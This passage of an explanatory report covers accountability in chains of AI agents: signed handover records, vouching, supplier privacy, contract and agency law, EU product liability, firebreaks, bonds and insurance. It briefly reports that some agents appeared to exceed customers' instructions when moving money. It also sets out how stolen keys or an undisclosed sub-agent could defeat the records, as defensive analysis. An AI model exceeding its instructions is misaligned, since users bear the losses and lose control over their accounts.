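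The hotel booker's credential shows that it had permission to book rooms, but doesn't connect the hotel booker to this particular confirmation. If the hotel booker signs a record naming the planner as its client, the signature doesn't show that the planner agreed. Someone who stole the hotel booker's key could name any company whose records they had seen.

Under the proposal, the handover would work like this.

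1. The hotel booker writes the confirmation.
2. The software that hosts the agent, which the AI model does not control, calculates a hash of the confirmation. It puts the hash in a record with the company's name, an expiry time, a number for one-time use and the record's position in the chain.
3. The planner's company and the hotel booker's company both sign the same description of the handover. It contains a hash of the planner's own record and all the details in the hotel booker's.
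4. The hotel booker's company signs the finished record and sends it with the confirmation.
5. Maya's software checks the signatures against a list of known companies and recalculates the hash. It rejects expired or reused records, and any chain with fewer records than its last entry declares.

Unlike in-toto, this design doesn't require anyone to plan the chain in advance, so it suits agents that choose their helpers as they go. Liu and Yu compared its most important part, the double signature, with two simpler designs in which only the company receiving the task signs.

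| Stolen keys | Forgery | One signature | Two signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel booker's | Names the planner as its client | Accepted | Rejected |
| Hotel booker's | Rewrites later records within its own company | Accepted | Accepted |
| Both companies' | Invents a handover between them | Accepted | Accepted |

The planner's company signs only after the hotel booker has produced its work, so the signature records the handover but doesn't prevent bad work. The company also has to be online then. If it refuses to sign or doesn't respond, the handover fails.

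Liu and Yu tested the design on one computer, with three programs standing in for separate companies and a real language model writing the text. All 30 tasks passed the checks and took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without any records. The evidence added 2,096 bytes. The simpler one-signature record took longer, 826 milliseconds, so differences this small are probably mostly chance variation in how long the model took to write. In another test, with machines in three Amazon data-centre zones, creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0. That test did not include a language model or the usual encryption of connections.

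The software also rejected all 27,000 chains that Liu and Yu had deliberately corrupted, but like Prakash's tests, this provides little evidence of how the software would handle attacks they didn't think of.

The design depends on each company's hosting software reporting accurately. Like a credential, it also can't reveal an undisclosed helper, since a company can sign another model's text as its own.

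### When one agent vouches for another

A client may be unable to check the parties further down a chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose "transitive accountability via attestation" for this situation. If A hires B and B hires C, B checks C's work and signs a report on it. A checks whether B is able to check C, but doesn't check C directly.

Suppose A needs product manuals translated, B manages the job and C translates. A could test B with 20 translated passages, each containing a planted error. If B finds 18 of the errors, A has good reason to think B can judge C's work. A can then rely on B's signed reports without dealing with C, and if a report turns out to be false, A can prove that B signed it.

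The scheme fails if B conceals C by delivering the translation as its own and signing no report, because A doesn't know to expect one. Liu and Yu's records wouldn't expose this either. A could require every delivery to include a signed statement from B that lists all its helpers or says there were none. B would then have to lie to conceal C, but A would still have to discover the lie. If B is an AI agent, A could also require it to run in trusted hardware, with a program that records every outside connection. No comparable check exists for a human B, who could get help by phone.

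The scheme is also weak if B profits from a good report. Suppose B finds a serious fault in C's work that would cost B $300 to fix. If B signs a clean report, it pays nothing unless A finds out. If A rechecks one report in ten and charges B $1,000 for a false one, lying costs B an average of $100, so B lies. To make lying cost more than the repair, A would have to recheck more than 30 percent of reports or charge more than $3,000 for a false one.

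A's test of B doesn't help here, because it measures whether B can recognise bad work, and B did find the fault. Tirole described the same temptation to hide faults among human supervisors, and the same remedies apply. B could pass on hard evidence, such as C's original files and B's marked-up corrections, or A could use a checker from outside the chain.

### Suppliers that want to stay private

B may have a respectable reason not to name C. Once A knows who does the translating, A can hire C directly and stop paying B. A list of suppliers can also reveal B's costs and methods to competitors, or show an attacker which smaller company to break into. C may also have asked for confidentiality. Other reasons are less respectable. Zhang and colleagues point out that AI developers forbid customers to resell access, so a reseller may hide its source to conceal that it is breaking this rule.

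B can give A useful evidence without naming C. For example, B can combine C's name with a long random number and send A the hash of the two. If a dispute arises, B reveals the name and the number, and A recalculates the hash to confirm that B hasn't substituted the name of a more convenient supplier. Without the random number, A could hash the names of likely translators until one matched.

A may care only about some property of C, such as whether C has a security certificate. B could then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true while keeping chosen details secret. B could prove that C is on a list of certified companies without revealing which one it is. If both sides trust an independent auditor, the auditor can see the names, promise not to share them, and give much the same assurance with less mathematics.

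Privacy makes it harder to tell whether a chain is complete. One of the simpler designs that Liu and Yu compared could let a company prove one earlier link without showing the others. They instead had the recipient check the whole chain, because someone who shows only selected links can leave a company out. A reasonable compromise is to hide the suppliers' names but not their number. B would state how many suppliers it used and send a hash for each, and an auditor could compare that number with B's payments.

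## Who answers for a subcontractor's or sub-agent's failure

Signed records can show which company gave a job to which, but a client who has lost money also needs to know who must compensate her. Courts and legislators settled most of that question for chains of people and firms long before AI.

### Contractors and subcontractors

Under American contract law, a contractor who hires a subcontractor still owes the client what it promised, unless the client agrees to release it. If a builder promises a watertight roof and the roofer he hires does the job badly, the client claims against the builder, and the builder then claims against the roofer.

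Liability depends partly on how the promise is worded. A builder who promised a watertight roof has broken the contract if it leaks, however careful everyone was. Consultants and other professionals often promise only reasonable care, so the client has to show that somebody was careless.

The client can also object to the handover itself if she has a substantial interest in a particular person doing or supervising the work. A portrait painter can't send a substitute, and a consultancy that won a contract because of a named expert may breach it by having a freelancer write the report, even if the report is decent.

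The rules are different for outsiders who have no contract with anyone in the chain. An employer is liable for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, but a firm that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. The main exception is for non-delegable duties. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed and caused a collision because a garage had repaired them badly three months earlier. California's supreme court held the driver liable, even though she hadn't been careless, because a car owner can't pass on the duty to keep the brakes working. The UK Supreme Court applied the same idea in 2013 to a local authority whose pupil suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by a contractor.

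The term "non-delegable" is slightly misleading, since the driver was free to hire a garage. Other acts can't be delegated at all, such as swearing to the truth of one's own statement. Under section 3.04 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), such an act doesn't count as the principal's if someone else performs it. The Restatement is a nonbinding summary of American law that courts often follow.

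### When someone may appoint a subagent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. A lawyer negotiating a client's settlement is an agent in this sense, but a freelancer who only delivers a translation usually isn't.

Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent to do part of the job is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The agent may appoint one only with actual or apparent authority. It has actual authority if the principal's words or actions lead it to reasonably believe that she wants it to appoint a subagent. It has apparent authority if her words or actions lead an outsider to reasonably believe the same thing. According to UpCounsel's *Subagents*, permission can be explicit, or it can come from trade custom or an emergency.

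California's Civil Code lists cases in which an agent may delegate without the principal's express permission. One is when the act is "purely mechanical", which might cover using software to add up a column of figures but hardly covers using it to draft a legal argument. Under *Ca. Civ. Code § 2351*, the original agent isn't responsible to third parties for a lawfully appointed subagent. If the agent had no authority to appoint one, the subagent works for the agent and has no legal connection with the principal.

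A lawyer who secretly gave a negotiation to a freelancer would therefore have exceeded her authority and be answerable for the freelancer's mistakes. The client could bring a claim against her without finding the freelancer.

### Why an AI agent can't answer for itself

An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and Kleinberger (2011), an American law textbook, excludes machines and computer programs even when they act as intermediaries. An AI agent also owns nothing, and nobody can sue it.

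This simplifies some chains. In the example of Maya's trip, three AI agents passed work from one to the next, but only Maya and the companies running the agents have legal duties. If one company runs both the planner and the hotel booker, it has done the whole job itself with two tools. If a different company runs the hotel booker, that company is a subcontractor.

Maya may also have to honour what her assistant agrees to. Nearly every American state has adopted a 1999 model law that lets two parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. A hotel could therefore hold Maya to a booking she never saw, at least if the assistant stayed within what she allowed.

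A promise of reasonable care gives the client less protection. The contractor is usually liable if a human subcontractor carelessly ruins a report, but if an AI agent ruins it in a way nobody could have foreseen, the client may have no carelessness to prove. Under German law, a firm is liable for the fault of anyone it uses to perform a contract as if the fault were its own, but lawyers disagree over whether this rule can apply to software, which can't be at fault. Replacing a person with an AI agent could therefore reduce a contractor's liability. A client can avoid this by getting the contractor to promise a result, such as accurate citations.

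### Courts and legislators on AI

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

Since January 2026, a California statute has ruled out a similar defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers companies at several points in a chain but doesn't specify how to divide liability among them. Each can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, or that another party was more at fault.

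The American case *Mobley v. Workday* shows how liability can reach a supplier. A job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software, used by many employers, discriminated against him. The judge ruled that Workday itself could be liable as the employers' agent because they had handed it the job of rejecting candidates. That ruling fits the Restatement because the alleged agent was the company, not its software. Later, in May 2025, the judge let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age-discrimination claim together.

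In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her pursue product liability claims against the company and against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case has not produced a final ruling on how a chain of companies should share the loss.

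### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that under the directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand. The company is liable without fault if a defect injures someone, causes psychological harm or destroys personal data, and no contract term can take away the victim's claim. A victim doesn't have to work out which firm in the chain was careless. If an AI agent that controls a home's heating overheats the boiler and burns someone, the injured person can claim from the company that sold the agent under its brand, even if the defect came from another company's model.

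The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It wouldn't help a company that had paid for a worthless report, or Maya if the hotel booker had spent $400 on a room that didn't exist. Most losses from undisclosed AI use are purely financial, so who pays for them still depends on the contracts.

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress (Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a 2026 party press release). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive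 binds governments, so victims generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has passed a law. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is outside the EU (CMS's *Transposition Time*).

National rules will differ even after countries pass their laws. One defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter a great deal for AI. Germany keeps this defence for most products, while Finland excludes it. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden may make it easier for victims to have a court presume a defect when the technology is too complex for them to prove one. Denmark plans to keep its own rule that distributors must prove they didn't make the product dangerous.

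A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, and members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly imposes duties on companies, enforced by fines that don't compensate the person who suffered the loss.

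### When an agent loses its user's money

American banks are trying to make customers bear the losses that AI agents cause. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will be responsible for any losses it causes, according to ActuIA. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports similar warnings from other large banks. JPMorgan also blocks outside agents that try to log in to customers' accounts. Axios reported that some agents had appeared to exceed customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

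A bank's warning doesn't settle the law, and a customer might still recover her money from the company that sold her the agent. But that company's terms probably limit what it will pay, so she could bear most of a loss she had no practical way to prevent.

Limiting what the agent can do may protect her better than a lawsuit would. The German firm Scalable Capital lets AI assistants place trades on its platform, but users have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money (Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*).

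### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues would apply the prime contractor's rule to AI agents, so that each party claims from the one it hired. They think long chains need something more, because nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit an agent many hops away. Their answer is a liability firebreak, a point fixed in advance by contract where an agent must either

1. accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, or
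2. stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

Since an AI agent has no money, the first option has to mean the company running it accepts the liability. They call this liability "non-transitive", which presumably means the company can't make the user claim from someone else instead, though it could still try to recover the money from its own suppliers. Data protection law already makes processors answer for their sub-processors in much the same way.

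Suppose Maya's planner is about to make a non-refundable booking through a hotel agent it has never used. With a firebreak there, the planner's company must either guarantee the booking or ask Maya first. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as financial trades, than for drafting an email.

### A $100,000 loss at the third hop

Suppose a retailer hires a consultancy to update its online prices. The consultancy hires a data firm, which hires a small studio, and the studio's AI agent publishes the wrong prices. The retailer loses $100,000 before anyone notices.

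The studio is insolvent and uninsured. The data firm's contract with the consultancy caps the firm's liability at $30,000. A court finds the studio 80 percent at fault and the data firm 20 percent at fault for not checking the studio's work. The consultancy did nothing careless. The table shows who bears the loss under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Retailer | Consultancy | Data firm | Studio |
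|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays only for its own fault | $80,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Firms at fault are jointly liable | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Firebreak at the consultancy | $0 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

Under fault-based liability, the studio owes $80,000 that it can't pay, so the retailer bears that share.

Under joint liability, the retailer can collect the whole loss from any firm at fault. It chooses the data firm because that firm has money. The cap doesn't protect the data firm, since the retailer never agreed to it. Its claim against the studio is worthless, so the data firm pays five times its share of the fault.

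With a firebreak, the consultancy pays the retailer in full and recovers $30,000 from the data firm. The ordinary rule for prime contractors would give the same result if the consultancy had promised correct prices without limiting its liability, but contractors often limit it. If the consultancy's contract with the retailer capped its liability at $40,000, the retailer would bear $60,000 of the loss, and the consultancy would bear $10,000 after recovering $30,000 from the data firm. A firebreak clause is therefore of little use unless it overrides such caps.

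The arrangement also affects who checks the work. Suppose this error had a 5 percent chance of happening and any of the first three parties could have caught it with a $2,000 check. A party has a financial reason to check if its expected loss is more than $2,000.

| Arrangement | Retailer's expected loss | Consultancy's | Data firm's | Who has reason to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own fault only | $4,000 | $0 | $1,000 | Retailer |
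| Joint liability | $0 | $0 | $5,000 | Data firm |
| Firebreak | $0 | $3,500 | $1,500 | Consultancy |

Under fault-based liability, only the retailer has a reason to check, and it may not know that the studio exists. Someone also has to establish who was at fault, and in a chain of AI agents even the best methods of tracing failures often identify the wrong agent.

Joint liability gives the data firm a reason to check the studio's work. The firm is closest to the studio and probably knows most about that work. But it may not realise how much it could lose if it thinks the $30,000 cap protects it. If the data firm were insolvent too, the retailer would bear the whole loss.

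A firebreak makes clear in advance who will pay, so each firm is less likely to leave the checking to another. It also gives the consultancy a reason to ask whether anyone below it uses AI. The studio has nothing left to lose in any of the three cases, although it could probably have caught the error most easily.

### Small suppliers and bonds

A consultancy that answers for everyone below it may refuse to hire small suppliers. It has little reason to risk $70,000 on a studio that can't pay for its mistakes when a large firm with good insurance is available. It will also charge more, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good, with poorer users relying on unchecked agents. They want a minimum level of reliability for everyone and compulsory checks for certain tasks, such as those involving payments or health data.

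Strict responsibility doesn't have to ruin small firms, though. With a firebreak higher up the chain, the client can recover her money without pursuing the studio. Under joint liability, the studio would be exposed to the whole loss if it were solvent. The EU directive similarly lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree not to reclaim compensation from that company. The victim still gets paid, but the small company has less reason to be careful.

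A bond can restore some of that reason. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a delegate deposit money before starting work and lose it if the work is bad. If the studio had deposited $10,000, the 5 percent chance of an error would have meant an expected loss of $500. The studio would then have had reason to make a check that cost less than $500, and it might well have been able to make one, because it knew what its AI agent had done.

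Under their proposal, a client disputing the work must deposit a matching bond within a set period, and a panel of people or AI agents decides any dispute that software can't settle. The bond discourages frivolous complaints, but also justified ones from clients with little cash. If an error comes to light after the period ends, the delegate loses only reputation. The fake references in Deloitte's Australian report surfaced more than a month after publication, so a short dispute period would have ended by then.

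A small supplier may not have $10,000 to lock up for every job. In construction, contractors often buy a surety bond instead, which is an insurer's promise to pay if the contractor fails to perform. The insurer can reclaim the money from the contractor, so it has a reason to examine the contractor before issuing the bond. Insurers could examine companies that run AI agents in the same way, although they know much less about how often agents fail.

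### What insurance covers

An intermediary that accepts full liability may also be unable to pay. If the consultancy has $25,000 and no insurance, the client can recover at most a quarter of a $100,000 loss from it. The problem could be worse with AI agents, because anyone can set up a company with almost no assets to run one. A client who relies on a firebreak should ask for proof of insurance and check that the policy covers AI.

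Many insurance policies may not cover the loss. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. That insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. The retailer's loss was financial, so the consultancy would need professional liability insurance, which covers losses from faulty work.

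Some insurers have begun excluding AI there too. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for professional liability and some other policies that removes cover for claims arising from the use of AI by "any person or entity". Under wording that broad, the consultancy could lose its cover because a studio it had never heard of used an AI agent. If nobody disclosed that use, the consultancy would not know it was uninsured, and the retailer would have a guarantee that the consultancy might be unable to pay.

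Insurers have also started selling cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. The policy could cover losses if an agent's error rate rose from 5 to 15 percent, but it might not cover the retailer's loss, which came from an error the agent was already expected to make 5 percent of the time.

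For European firms, an insurance policy written for the old product liability law may also not match the new one. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release aimed at German insurance brokers, warns that businesses may have gaps in their cover and urges brokers to review existing policies. Brokers have a commercial interest in such reviews, but Reed Smith also advises companies to check their cover for software, data loss and psychological injury.

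Insurance can also weaken incentives. A consultancy whose policy pays for every loss has less reason to spend $2,000 on a check. Insurers usually respond by making the customer pay the first part of each claim. With a $50,000 deductible, the consultancy's expected loss would be $2,500, so the check would still be worthwhile.

### Blaming the nearest person

Strict responsibility can also fall on someone who had little control. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for a person whose main function in an automated system is to take the blame when it fails. An employee who has to approve 500 AI-written prices an hour can't check them properly, but he will be on record as having approved any that are wrong.

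The second firebreak option could put users in this position. If the planner's company escapes liability whenever Maya clicks "approve", it has an incentive to ask her often and explain little. She may bear the loss on a booking she approved without reading. Tomašev and colleagues recommend interrupting people only when a task is important or uncertain, but they don't say who should be liable once the user approves.

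Approval should shift the loss to Maya only if she had the information, the time and a real chance to refuse. If the planner told her that the hotel was unverified and the booking non-refundable, it is fair for her to bear that risk. If it only asked her to confirm "travel arrangements", the planner's company should still pay.

An employer can likewise take responsibility for a worker's failure when it sets the worker's pace. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the two law firms paid rather than the associate who had drafted the brief.
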